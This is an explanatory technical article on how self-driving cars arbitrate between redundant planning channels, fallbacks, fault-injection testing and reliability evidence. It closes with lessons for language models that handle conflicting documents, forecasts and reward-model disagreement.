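The first level covers brief faults. If the lane-following behaviour produces one bad trajectory, the only other behaviour available may be a lane change that leads away from the route. Continuing the last plan keeps the car in its lane until lane following works again. The age limit stops the car from relying too long on outdated information about its surroundings.

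In the running example, suppose the car has begun to pass the obstacle on the left when both channels start to deliver undrivable plans. The car continues to pass, following its last accepted plan. If another vehicle then moves towards the space on the left, that plan may fail the check, and the car brakes along the stored trajectory. The stored trajectory can also fail if the other vehicle moves in a way the worst-case prediction did not allow for, and the car then makes an emergency stop.

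The arbiter sometimes uses a fallback before it has tried every ordinary behaviour. When a lane change produced a damaged trajectory in one of Orzechowski's tests, the arbiter continued the previous lane-change trajectory without first checking the plan to stay in the lane. But it used the stored fail-safe trajectory only if no ordinary plan passed the checker, because hard braking is uncomfortable and holds up the traffic behind.

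### Why nothing checks the emergency stop

Rejecting a plan helps only if the car has something else to do. If the checker could also reject the emergency stop, the arbiter might end a cycle with no command. Orzechowski therefore exempts only the emergency stop from the check, even though it may fail the worst-case test. Braking is usually still the best response when, for instance, another driver has ignored the right of way.

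No checker verifies the emergency stop, so it has to be reliable by itself. Spieker and colleagues require it to be simple and deterministic, and to work without any knowledge of the surroundings, so the car can still stop if it has lost its map or its perception has failed. If the car also can't estimate its own motion, the control software has to apply the brakes directly, without following a trajectory.

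A car that responds by braking in a straight line can leave its lane on a bend. Braking from 25 m/s at 8 m/s², it travels 39 m before it stops. On a bend with a radius of 400 m, a straight line of that length ends about 1.9 m outside the curve of the lane. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.75 m to spare on each side, so it would stop partly outside its lane. Holding the current steering angle would work better on the bend, but would be wrong for a car in the middle of a swerve.

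### Tests with damaged plans

Orzechowski tested the fallbacks in a simulation of a 6 km test route in Karlsruhe. In randomly chosen cycles, the software moved two thirds of the points on a planned trajectory half a metre to the left or right, producing a zigzag that no car can drive. For comparison, a version without the checker followed every plan from the preferred behaviour.

| Test | Without the checker | With the checker and fallbacks |
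|---|---|---|
| Junction with other traffic, 50% chance of damage | Left its lane at times and took more than 90 s | Stayed in its lane and took 34.1 s |
| Whole route without other traffic, 10% chance of damage | Left its lane several times and got stuck after 5.47 km and 22 min 45 s | Completed 6.04 km in 13 min 38 s |

Over the full route, the unchecked car drifted into the wrong lane near the end, could not reach the lane for its last turn, and stopped at the junction. The checked car mostly alternated between its preferred behaviour and the last plan. It switched far more often than the unchecked car but drove more steadily, because continuing the last plan doesn't change the car's path.

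The experiment used faults that this design handles well. If damage strikes half of all cycles independently, the probability of ten damaged plans in a row is only about 1 in 1,000, so a good plan usually arrives before the old one expires. A software error that spoiled every plan on a particular bend would outlast the age limit and bring the car to a stop. The zigzags were also easy to recognise, whereas a smooth trajectory towards a pedestrian the perception module had missed would have passed every test. The experiment damaged only the ordinary behaviours, so it doesn't show what happens when a fallback is also faulty.

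A second experiment tested the check for collisions. The car had to leave a lane that was about to end, while a faster car with right of way followed about 5.8 m behind in the next lane. Orzechowski had altered the lane-change behaviour so that it accepted gaps this small and ignored other traffic once the lane change had started. Without the checker, the car began to change lanes at 1.9 seconds and the two cars collided at 5.3 seconds. With the checker, the car stayed in its lane, slowed down, let the other car pass, and changed lanes at 8.2 seconds.

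The second car avoided the collision by following its lane, an ordinary behaviour that passed the check, so it didn't need any of the three fallback levels. Spieker and colleagues describe the result as a reduction in accident risk. A scenario built to make one behaviour fail shows that the checker can catch that failure, but not how much safer the car would be in traffic. The institute's test car has used an arbitration graph on public roads since 2020, but in an earlier version without these checks.

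The worst-case test ignores road users who don't have right of way, although they can still cause a collision. It also assumes that everyone else may do the worst possible thing at the same time, which can make the car overcautious. Orzechowski considers testing dangers one at a time, such as a child running into the road or an oncoming car swerving. The car could then drive less cautiously, but the test would miss the case in which the oncoming car swerves because of the child.

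### What a fallback needs when the main channel has failed

The Karlsruhe fallbacks protect the car against a bad plan, but they are part of the same software as the ordinary behaviours, so the car loses all of them at once if the computer crashes. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2023) instead puts the fallback in a separate safety channel.

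In Lodder and colleagues' design, a health monitor detects a fault, locates it and estimates its severity. After a mild fault, the car drives on with reduced abilities. After a severe one, the safety channel immediately takes over steering and braking and stops the car. In their example of a power-steering failure, the safety channel calculates its steering commands from the monitor's estimate of how well the steering still responds, so it depends on the monitor having measured the fault correctly.

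The equipment a fallback needs depends on what the car is supposed to do with it:

| | Emergency stop in a straight line | Stored fail-safe trajectory | Drive to the shoulder or beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of the surroundings | Not needed | Needed to recheck the trajectory | Needed throughout |
| Steering | Only to keep the wheels straight | Needed | Needed |
| Brakes and measurements of the car's own motion | Needed | Needed | Needed |
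| Computing and power | For a few seconds | For a few seconds | For as long as the drive takes |

A backup computer needs its own power supply, or it will shut down when the main one loses power. It must also be running before it is needed, because a car at 25 m/s travels 50 m during a two-second start-up. The backup must already hold a copy of the latest fail-safe trajectory. The two-channel BMW design described earlier also gives each channel its own brakes and steering.

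### Where the car should stop

Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a "minimal risk condition" is only a stable, stopped condition that is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available, and the SAE document that defines the term is not presented as a safety standard.

Stopping in the lane takes the least time and equipment, and it is often the only choice after a severe failure. But the car becomes an obstacle that every driver behind has to notice in time. Stopping on the shoulder keeps the car out of the way, but the steering has to work and the shoulder has to be free.

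Lodder and colleagues compare braking as soon as the car detects the fault with moving onto the shoulder first and braking there. Their controller allows at most 3.5 m/s² of braking and 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration. At those limits, a car at 25 m/s needs about 2.6 seconds to move 3.5 m sideways. If it brakes from the start, it reaches the shoulder at about 16 m/s and needs another 35 m to stop. If it waits, it arrives at full speed and needs 89 m of free shoulder, but the drivers behind hardly have to slow down. Lodder and colleagues therefore let the car brake outside its lane if the shoulder is long enough, and inside the lane otherwise. Their planned path to the shoulder does not yet account for traffic in the way.

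A third possibility is to drive on to an exit or a car park. This avoids stopping in a tunnel, but the car has already lost part of its equipment and may have no second fallback. Driving 2 km at 15 m/s takes 133 seconds, almost 19 times as long as braking to a stop from 25 m/s at 3.5 m/s², so a second failure is correspondingly more likely. Driving on is therefore reasonable if the car has lost one of several cameras, but not if it has lost one of two braking systems.

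European law largely lets the manufacturer decide what the car does when no plan is accepted. EU Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022, covers fully automated vehicles and requires them to stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. The car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², although it may brake harder after a severe failure. At 4 m/s², a car travelling at 25 m/s needs 78 m to stop. It may set off again only after its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

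### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi, from the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her, stopped, and then moved off again with her underneath. Cruise commissioned a report on its conduct from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman combines the timelines from both.

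| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the robotaxi's video and sound |
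| 5.8 | Slipping wheels trigger a mode that gradually slows the robotaxi |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to its final stop after dragging her about 6 m |

The robotaxi had a suitable fallback, an emergency stop, but pulled over instead. According to Cruise, the software would have made the emergency stop if it had not mistaken the collision for a side impact. A map error contributed by keeping the software from recognising that the robotaxi was already in the outermost lane. From there, pulling over would have gained little even if nobody had been under the car.

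Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that looks for faults would have detected nothing. The software chose its fallback based on its tracking of the pedestrian just before the impact, when the robotaxi's body largely hid her from the lidar. But the robotaxi had also tracked her for more than half a minute, and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout the drag. An arbiter could use such evidence by assuming that a person who disappears right beside the car is still there until the sensors show otherwise.

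Koopman argues that the robotaxi should not have moved again without permission from the remote staff. They connected within five seconds, but the robotaxi was already pulling over by then. A short wait would have given them time to intervene. A rule against all movement after a collision would go too far, since a car can come to rest on a railway crossing. But on a street with a speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h), staying in the lane for a few more seconds would have added very little risk.

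It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Cruise writes that the collision was unavoidable, but Exponent calculated that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented it. At the robotaxi's speed of about 8.2 m/s, stopping at 8 m/s² takes a little over 4 m, which leaves less than 0.3 seconds to react. Whether the collision was avoidable therefore depends on how quickly one expects the software to react. Before the first collision, the robotaxi had also accelerated while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

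Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the collision-detection subsystem could wrongly make the car pull over after a crash.

### Handing the decision to the driver

A Level 3 car has to keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins its minimal risk manoeuvre, though the car may begin it immediately after a severe failure. The regulation originally applied only up to 60 km/h, but an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

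At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 m in ten seconds. If the driver doesn't respond in that time and the car then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 163 m to stop. It therefore has to perceive, plan and steer on its own for more than 500 m after alerting the driver. At 60 km/h, the same sequence takes about 200 m.

A handover works for changes the car can anticipate, such as the rain and the clearing traffic jam in BMW's specification. It can't settle the conflict in the running example, where the car reaches the obstacle about two seconds after the last point where it could have stopped. A driver who has been reading would need those two seconds just to work out that there are two ways past it.

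### When many cars ask for help at once

A robotaxi has no driver to ask, so the company running it employs remote staff, who usually answer a question or confirm a choice while the car continues to drive itself. Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, a remote operator may intervene but may not drive the vehicle. This arrangement avoids steering over a mobile connection, but the car still has to wait for an answer.

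On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune (2025) reported. Many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. Some put on their hazard lights and did not cross, while others stopped in the middle, so drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. On the day of the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. So many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which Waymo's account doesn't mention. From the street, a car that has lost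 its connection looks the same as one waiting for an answer, so it is hard to say how many cars stopped for each reason.

A small excess of requests is enough to cause long waits. Suppose ten staff each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 30 arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait ten minutes. Even if requests then fall to ten a minute, the staff need another 20 minutes to clear the queue.

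The cars' requests also depended on each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car's request may not help until staff have moved the car in its way, which may be further back in the queue. This order is difficult to manage if the system treats every request separately.

Remote help is vulnerable to common-cause failure because one power cut can both increase the number of requests and weaken the connection. The car therefore needs a fallback for when nobody answers. It can request help before it enters the junction, wait for a limited time, and then either proceed as at a four-way stop or park at the kerb. Waymo eventually did something similar for its whole fleet when it paused the service, directed its cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

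Waymo has since begun sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. It introduced staff confirmations as a precaution in its early days and considers them unsuited to its present scale. Fewer requests would shorten the queue but would also remove checks on the cars' judgement. Whether the cars can do without those checks depends on how often staff overruled them, which Waymo does not report.

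Axios warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could become an obstruction in an earthquake, flood or fire. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman calls on regulators to demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly, since they responded wrongly to a blackout.

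## Testing whether conflicts are resolved safely

A smooth test drive is weak evidence that an arbiter works, because serious conflicts are rare and the channels may have agreed throughout the drive. An assessor, such as a regulator or an independent safety engineer, therefore needs evidence about the conflicts themselves. It helps to ask for it in this order, since each item depends on the ones before it:

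1. The list of conflicts: which modules can contradict each other, about what, and how the car notices.
2. The rule for each conflict: which output the car follows, by when, and what it does if the rule gives no answer.
3. The argument that the channels fail independently: which sensors, software, maps, training data and power supplies they share, and what happens when a shared part fails.
4. The tests: what the testers broke on purpose, how the car responded, and which parts of the logic engineers have proved correct.
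5. The record from the road: how often conflicts occur in service and how they end.

A rule has to be specific enough that a test can refute it. For the running example, a developer could write that the car keeps the side it chose in the previous cycle, passes on the side away from oncoming traffic if it has not yet chosen, and starts braking 60 m before the obstacle if it still hasn't chosen a side. Testers can check each part of this rule, but they can't check one such as "the car selects the safest trajectory" until the developer defines "safest".

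### What the technical standards ask for

Four standards cover parts of this list, but none prescribes a particular voting rule or a way to choose between left and right.

The second edition of ISO 26262 (2018) covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic parts. A design that relies on redundancy needs an analysis of failures that could affect both redundant parts at once. According to *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, the analysis must cover each fault on its own, and pairs of faults where they are plausible. Combinations of three or more faults count as safe unless the car's safety concept requires otherwise.

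ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by design limitations, called functional insufficiencies, that exist even when every part works as built. Developers look for the conditions that trigger such a hazard, improve the function and test it again. *The Safety Shell* points out that this process can't guarantee that they find every hazard. Disagreement between two different channels can reveal a missed hazard during a drive, but it doesn't show which channel is wrong, because neither measures the truth directly.

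UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) requires the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe. The developer must address common causes that could make redundant parts fail together, and must keep measuring safety after release. The standard sets no pass mark, such as a number of test kilometres. ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, gives guidance on designing and validating automated driving at Levels 3 and 4, including how the car keeps driving with reduced abilities after a failure.

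### Making one module wrong, late or silent

In fault injection, testers deliberately make one module wrong, late or silent and observe what the rest of the car does. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a fault-injection rig that connects driving hardware to a simulator. The rig delays sensor data, shifts the assumed position or angle of a sensor, and flips individual bits in the processors. It treats data as missing if it arrives later than the perception software allows, so a late module can have the same effect as a silent one.

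*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) measured how dangerous different errors are. A simulated car had to cross a one-way street while five cars with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h. Its control software looked for a gap in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to reach it. The experimenters injected errors by altering the list of detected cars as it passed from perception to control. They ran 9,661 simulations with these errors and 8,695 without.

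| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with normal runs |
|---|---|
| A car is missing | 5.2 times |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.9 times |
| Positions are rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.5 times |
| An imaginary car appears | 2.2 times |
| Data is 0.29 or 0.58 s late | 1.8 times |
| Distances are too long or too short | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

Detecting cars that weren't there more than doubled the odds of a collision, which supports the view that false alarms are dangerous as well as annoying. The figures probably understate the danger of lasting errors. In half of the test conditions, the software decided once, at the start of each run, whether to inject the error, with a probability between 1% and 50%, so on average about four in five of those runs had none.

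The smallest distance to another car also fell, from an average of 8.6 m to 7.0 m. But it fell almost as much when errors were rare as when they were frequent, so part of the change may come from the injection software or another difference between the two sets of runs. An assessor should ask for control runs in which the injection software is active but changes nothing.

The car in the previous study had one channel and no arbiter, so the results show how harmful each error is when nothing catches it. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested several safety functions that can contradict each other. They ran 120 simulations for each type of fault on OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead. When they falsified that distance by 10 to 38 m, every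 run without safety functions ended in an accident. An emergency brake prevented all of these accidents when it had its own sensor, but only 19% of them when it relied on the falsified distance.

Chen and colleagues then falsified the distance and the steering together. They also simulated a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds, and a safety check that limits acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s².

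| Active safety functions | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Driver | 69% |
| Driver and safety check | 38% |
| Driver, safety check and emergency brake using falsified data | 50% |
| Driver, safety check and emergency brake with its own sensor | 52% |

The rate fell from 69% to 38% with only the driver and the safety check, then rose to about 50% when the emergency brake was added. Chen and colleagues nevertheless attribute the overall fall to the emergency brake, which had the highest priority and overrode the driver. Testers can avoid this kind of mistake by adding one function at a time and repeating the same runs after each addition.

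The choice of faults also matters. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), none of the randomly chosen errors led to a hazardous situation, so surviving random faults is a weak test. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) searches for harmful faults by adjusting simulated camera and lidar faults with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most promising candidates. The search found faults that made Apollo, Baidu's driving software, violate safety requirements, and physical experiments supported the practical relevance of the results.

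### A test matrix for the running example

The tests use the deadlines calculated earlier. At 25 m/s, the car must start braking at least 52 m before the obstacle to stop, or start steering at least 40 m before it to go around.

| Case | What the testers do | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels right but opposite | Leave both channels unchanged and start the car within a few centimetres of the obstacle's centre line | Pass on one side with a gap of about 0.5 m, or stop, without changing sides too late |
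| One channel wrong | Delete the obstacle from one channel, then repeat with the other | Follow the channel that detects the obstacle, or stop |
| Both channels wrong | Delete the obstacle from both channels | Brake because a checker or emergency brake with its own sensor detects the obstacle |
| Checker wrong | Make it accept a plan to drive straight on, then make it reject both good plans | Brake through a separate safety function in the first test, and make a controlled stop in the second |
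| Arbiter late | Delay its decision by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 s, then silence it completely | Start braking in time without its decision |

The starting position in the first row is deliberate. Suppose an arbiter is slow to decide only when the car is within 2 cm of the centre line. If testers chose starting positions at random across a width of 1 m, the car would pass 96% of the tests, and a short series of tests might not reveal the problem.

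If both channels miss the obstacle, the arbiter has no safe plan to choose, and a car without an independent checker or brake will crash. Testers should still run this case and report the result, because it shows how much the design depends on the channels not failing together.

In the last row, the car travels 12.5 m during a half-second delay. If the arbiter itself has to trigger the braking, it must decide to brake about 65 m before the obstacle. If the arbiter stops sending commands, another component has to apply the brakes, such as a brake controller that stops the car after several cycles without a command.

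Testers could add two variations from the simulations in *The Safety Shell*: the imaginary pedestrian mentioned earlier, and a real object that a channel detects only 0.1 to 1.1 seconds before the collision. At 25 m/s, even 1.1 seconds leaves 27.5 m, which is too short to stop or swerve in the running example. Braking from there would still cut the impact speed to about 17 m/s, so testers should record that speed as well as whether the car hit the obstacle.

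### Searching every state of the switching logic

Engineers can use model checking, in addition to individual tests, to verify the logic that switches between channels. They describe the logic as a set of states and the steps between them, and a program searches all the states the logic can reach for one that violates a requirement. If the program finds one, it outputs the steps that lead there. The search gets harder with every added component, because each one multiplies the number of possible states.

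BMW's engineers used this method on their two-channel system, which has one normal mode and three fallback modes. In the first fallback mode, the main channel keeps driving after a failure in the fallback channel. In the second, the fallback channel drives using the main brakes and steering, and in the third it uses its own brakes and steering. Seven small state machines together determine the mode, and their states can combine in more than 6,000 ways.

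The engineers listed 48 possible faults. The order of two faults can change the correct response, so there were 48 × 47, or 2,256, double faults to check. After each fault, the logic had to activate a working fallback within 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 5 m. Checking the double faults took seven days on an ordinary computer. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020) describes how the engineers limited the length of the fault sequences to keep the search manageable.

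The search found one error. If a communication link recovered at a particular moment, the logic could activate two modes at once. A road test would have been unlikely to reproduce that timing.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Each channel detects its own failures.
- Other measures prevent one cause from disabling both channels.
- The car recognises corrupted messages and treats them as missing.
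- The state machines all act in step, although the real ones run on separate computers. The engineers let faults occur at any time to compensate for this.

The requirements need checking too, because the program tests what the engineers wrote, which may differ from what they meant. One formula in the BMW paper should prevent two modes from being active together. As printed, it prevents the first fallback mode from being active together with itself, which would forbid that mode altogether. This is probably a misprint, but the same error in the real requirements would make the program check the wrong condition. To guard against such errors, the engineers deliberately reversed requirements and confirmed that the program reported a violation.

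In *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* (2019), Krook, Svensson and colleagues applied model checking to an experimental car that drives between two car parks. Its supervisor chooses between planners for car parks and for roads. If the GPS or one of these planners fails, the supervisor requests a stop beside the road. If the car can't plan that stop, it brakes immediately.

The program confirmed all seven requirements in 247 seconds, including that the car always stops eventually and that it uses the emergency brake only after the safe-stop planner has failed. Krook and colleagues also tested a statement that should be false, that the car never reaches its destination. The program refuted it in 0.6 seconds, which showed that the model allowed a complete trip.

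This proof assumes that the emergency brake always works, that the ordinary planner can always stop the car at the end of its path, and that the car detects a GPS failure. Krook and colleagues then simulated a GPS failure, first in software and then on the real car. The car stopped beside the road in both tests. They acknowledge that the planner may find no safe place to stop, in which case the emergency brake would probably leave the car in a traffic lane.

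Neither proof shows that a car would avoid the obstacle in the running example. If a channel doesn't detect the obstacle, it reports no failure, so the switching logic has nothing to act on.

### How many hours of driving are enough

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of no failure in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below a limit, testers need enough failure-free hours that a system at the limit would have only a 5% chance of running that long without a failure. This requires λ*T* to be about 3, so the test has to last about three times the average interval between failures at the limit.

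| Claim, with 95% confidence | Hours needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Less than one failure per 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| Less than one failure per 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| Less than one failure per million hours | 3 million |

A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would take about eight years to drive 3 million hours. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The test conditions also have to match the roads and weather in which the car will operate. Strictly speaking, the count starts again after every software change that could affect safety.

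### Does testing the channels separately save time?

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) claims that validating each subsystem separately takes "tens of thousands (instead of millions) of hours". If two subsystems each fail less than once in 1,000 hours and fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is below 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Showing that a subsystem fails less than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 failure-free hours, while showing the one-in-a-million rate by testing the whole car takes about 3 million.

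The multiplication leaves out how long each failure lasts. If each failure lasts *d* hours, two independent channels that each fail once in 1,000 hours will be down at the same time about 2*d* times per million hours. That is about once in 180 million hours if failures last 10 seconds, but once in 50,000 hours if they go unnoticed for ten hours.

It also assumes that the arbiter always follows the working channel. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Forrai, Neelgundmath and colleagues, accounts for arbiter failure by multiplying the reliability of the redundant channels by that of the arbiter. An arbiter that fails once in 100,000 hours would by itself put the failure rate at ten times the target of one per million hours.

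The assumption that the two channels fail independently is the hardest to justify. If 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the channels fail together about once in 100,000 hours, ten times the target rate. To meet the target, the shared proportion must stay below 0.1%. The 3,000-hour tests can't show this, because a successful test contains no failures and so provides no information about whether failures coincide.

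Testers could measure the dependence directly by collecting failures of one channel and checking whether the other worked each time. By the same arithmetic, they would need 3,000 failures, with the other channel working in all of them, to show that both fail together in less than 0.1% of such cases. At one failure per 1,000 hours, collecting them would take 3 million hours of driving. Driving in fog or low sun, simulation and fault injection can produce failures much faster, but the result then depends on how well the test conditions represent real driving.

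Mobileye's claim therefore holds only to the extent that its subsystems fail independently. It is reasonable to expect some independence because one subsystem uses only cameras, the other uses only radar and lidar, and Mobileye develops them with separate test fleets. But both apply the same safety rules, RSS, to their models of the surroundings, so a false assumption in those rules could affect both. Mobileye does not report failure rates or how often the subsystems fail together. Testing each subsystem separately is still worthwhile because it reveals weaknesses that the other would hide.

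### What to measure on the road

Once the car is in service, five measurements can reveal a bad arbiter. Each can also mislead.

| Measurement | What a high value may indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements per hour | A sensor or channel has degraded | The rate is also low when both channels make the same mistake. |
| Switches per hour | The arbiter can't stick to a decision | Switches between nearly identical plans are harmless. |
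| False interventions | The checker is too strict | After the car has braked, nobody can observe whether it would have crashed. |
| Missed interventions | The checker is too lax, or shares an error with the planner | Most end without a crash and leave no entry in the log. |
| Share of driving time in fallback | The main channel is often unusable | The share is also low when the car fails to notice that the main channel is wrong. |

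Reviewers need to know what a car's channels disagreed about, as well as how often they disagreed. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) proposes a design that compares the channels' models of the surroundings, predictions, plans and assessments of traffic rules. In one example, one channel plans to stop while two others plan to drive on. If the car records all this information, reviewers can tell whether the channels disagreed about what was on the road or only about what to do.

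Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, show that the use of fallbacks can reveal little by itself. They injected faulty commands that made a simulated car skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or use up its travel budget, and tested each monitoring method in 108 runs.

| Monitoring method | Average fallbacks per run | Successful trips |
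|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44% |
| Simplex, checking only driving safety | 1.4 | 44% |
| Prediction of driving safety | 2.8 | 48% |
| Prediction of driving safety and the rest of the trip | 5.4 | 73% |
| Check of the trip's current state | 30.3 | 44% |
| Collision-avoidance method (ORCA) | 49.6 | 40% |

The best method used the fallback more often than some methods and far less often than others. An operator who tried only to minimise fallbacks would have chosen no monitoring. The results concern completed trips, so they don't show which method would prevent the most crashes.

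Missed interventions are especially hard to count during test drives, because an attentive driver often takes over first. Forrai and colleagues found that test drivers started 89% of the disengagements that companies reported, and the cars started 11%. In the same reports, Apple's cars had one disengagement every 21 miles, Waymo's one every 17,060 miles and Cruise's one every 95,901 miles. These figures depend on where the cars drove and how cautious their drivers were, as well as on how good the software was.

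Reviewing random samples is more reliable than counting alerts. If reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen disagreements and find no wrong decision, they can be 95% confident that the arbiter decides wrongly in less than 1% of disagreements. They also need samples of driving in which the channels agreed, because only those samples will include obstacles that both channels missed.

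## Which lessons carry over to other AI systems that combine several sources

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, must also handle contradictory sources. Two documents may answer a question differently, or a user's request may conflict with the developer's instructions. Some developers put the same question to several models and use the most common answer. Many also train their models with a reward model, a second network that learns which answers people prefer from comparisons those people have made, although they often disagree with each other.

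Studies from 2025 and 2026 make it possible to test whether five lessons from self-driving cars apply to other AI systems that combine several sources. The lessons are to choose between alternatives instead of blending them, set priorities in advance, distrust agreement between sources that share errors, have a different and simpler component check the output, and keep a safe default.

### Choosing between contradictory documents

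Suppose one medical guideline recommends treatment A alone, another recommends treatment B alone, and half of each treatment is worse than either. A model that blends the two guidelines then gives bad advice, because a mix of two acceptable options isn't always acceptable.

Some formulas for combining evidence can favor an option that both sources gave little weight. Suppose the first guideline puts 90% of its weight on A and 10% on a third treatment, C, while the second puts 90% on B and 10% on C. Dempster's rule, a classical method, multiplies the weights on matching claims, discards every contradictory combination and scales up what is left. A and B drop out because each has no weight in one of the guidelines, so C ends up with 100%. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) describes a rule that can instead move the contradictory weight, here 99%, to "don't know", which leaves C with 1%.

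Language models seem more likely to pick one document and not mention the other. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested this by placing two contradictory answers to the same question in texts of about 1,000 or 25,000 words. With the short texts, almost every response gave one answer without mentioning the other. The prompt asked for only a person's full name, which left no room for a caveat, but the models still didn't mention most contradictions when the experimenters removed that instruction.

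These models avoided the harmful blend, but their users couldn't tell that there had been a choice. That matters little when a car passes an obstacle on the left, but a patient who reads only about treatment A may have had a good reason to prefer B.

The right response also depends on the kind of conflict. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) distinguishes contradictions caused by outdated information, by misinformation and by conflicting opinions or research. The model should follow the newer guideline if the other is out of date, but report both positions if experts disagree. This is similar to the distinction in a self-driving car between conflicts over facts and conflicts over which manoeuvre to make.

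*ARCagent* (2026) applies this to ME/CFS, a chronic illness for which official guidelines contradict each other. It adds a registry of which guidelines disagree and on which claims, so the language model doesn't have to detect the conflicts while writing. The answer then gives the source of each position.

### Why averaging works for forecasts

Probabilities are different because any number between two valid probabilities is also valid. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 90%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event happens, the two forecasters score 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. Their averaged forecast of 75% scores 0.0625.

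Under the Brier score, an averaged forecast never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average, because the score squares errors and so penalises large ones disproportionately. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) uses this argument to explain why the mean of ten forecasts from a language model did much better than a single forecast. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten separate GPT-5.1 forecasts per question lowered the Brier score by 6.6%, from 0.152 to 0.142.

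But the guarantee concerns the average forecaster, and the best one can still do better than the average of the forecasts, as the forecaster who said 90% did in the example. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found the same in a tournament in which language models and human experts predicted how new ventures would do. Several groups, from the top three models to all 20 models combined with the humans, did worse than the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaging is still useful when nobody knows in advance which forecaster will be best.

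A forecast is only an input to a decision. A doctor can average two estimates of the chance that treatment A will work, but must then choose one treatment.

### When people disagree about the best answer

A typical reward model gives each answer a score and uses the difference between two scores to predict how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other. If 60% of people prefer detailed answers to short ones, the detailed answer's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 90% prefer them, the difference is about 2.2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that disagreement shrinks this difference instead of appearing as uncertainty.

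A difference of 0.41 could mean that everyone slightly prefers detailed answers, or that 60% of people strongly want them and 40% strongly dislike them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) explains that nobody can recover the separate preferences from data that no longer show who made each judgement, because infinitely many mixtures of people produce the same percentages.

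Pooling people's judgments makes sense when they disagree because some of them have made mistakes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists this explanation of disagreement among the assumptions behind the usual training method, but notes that some disagreement reflects real differences in values. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined one such case, the line between hateful and merely offensive posts. Its results suggest that training on majority labels makes a classifier overconfident on the posts people disagree about. The study covers one dataset and one family of models, and the extension of its findings to reward models is only a hypothesis.

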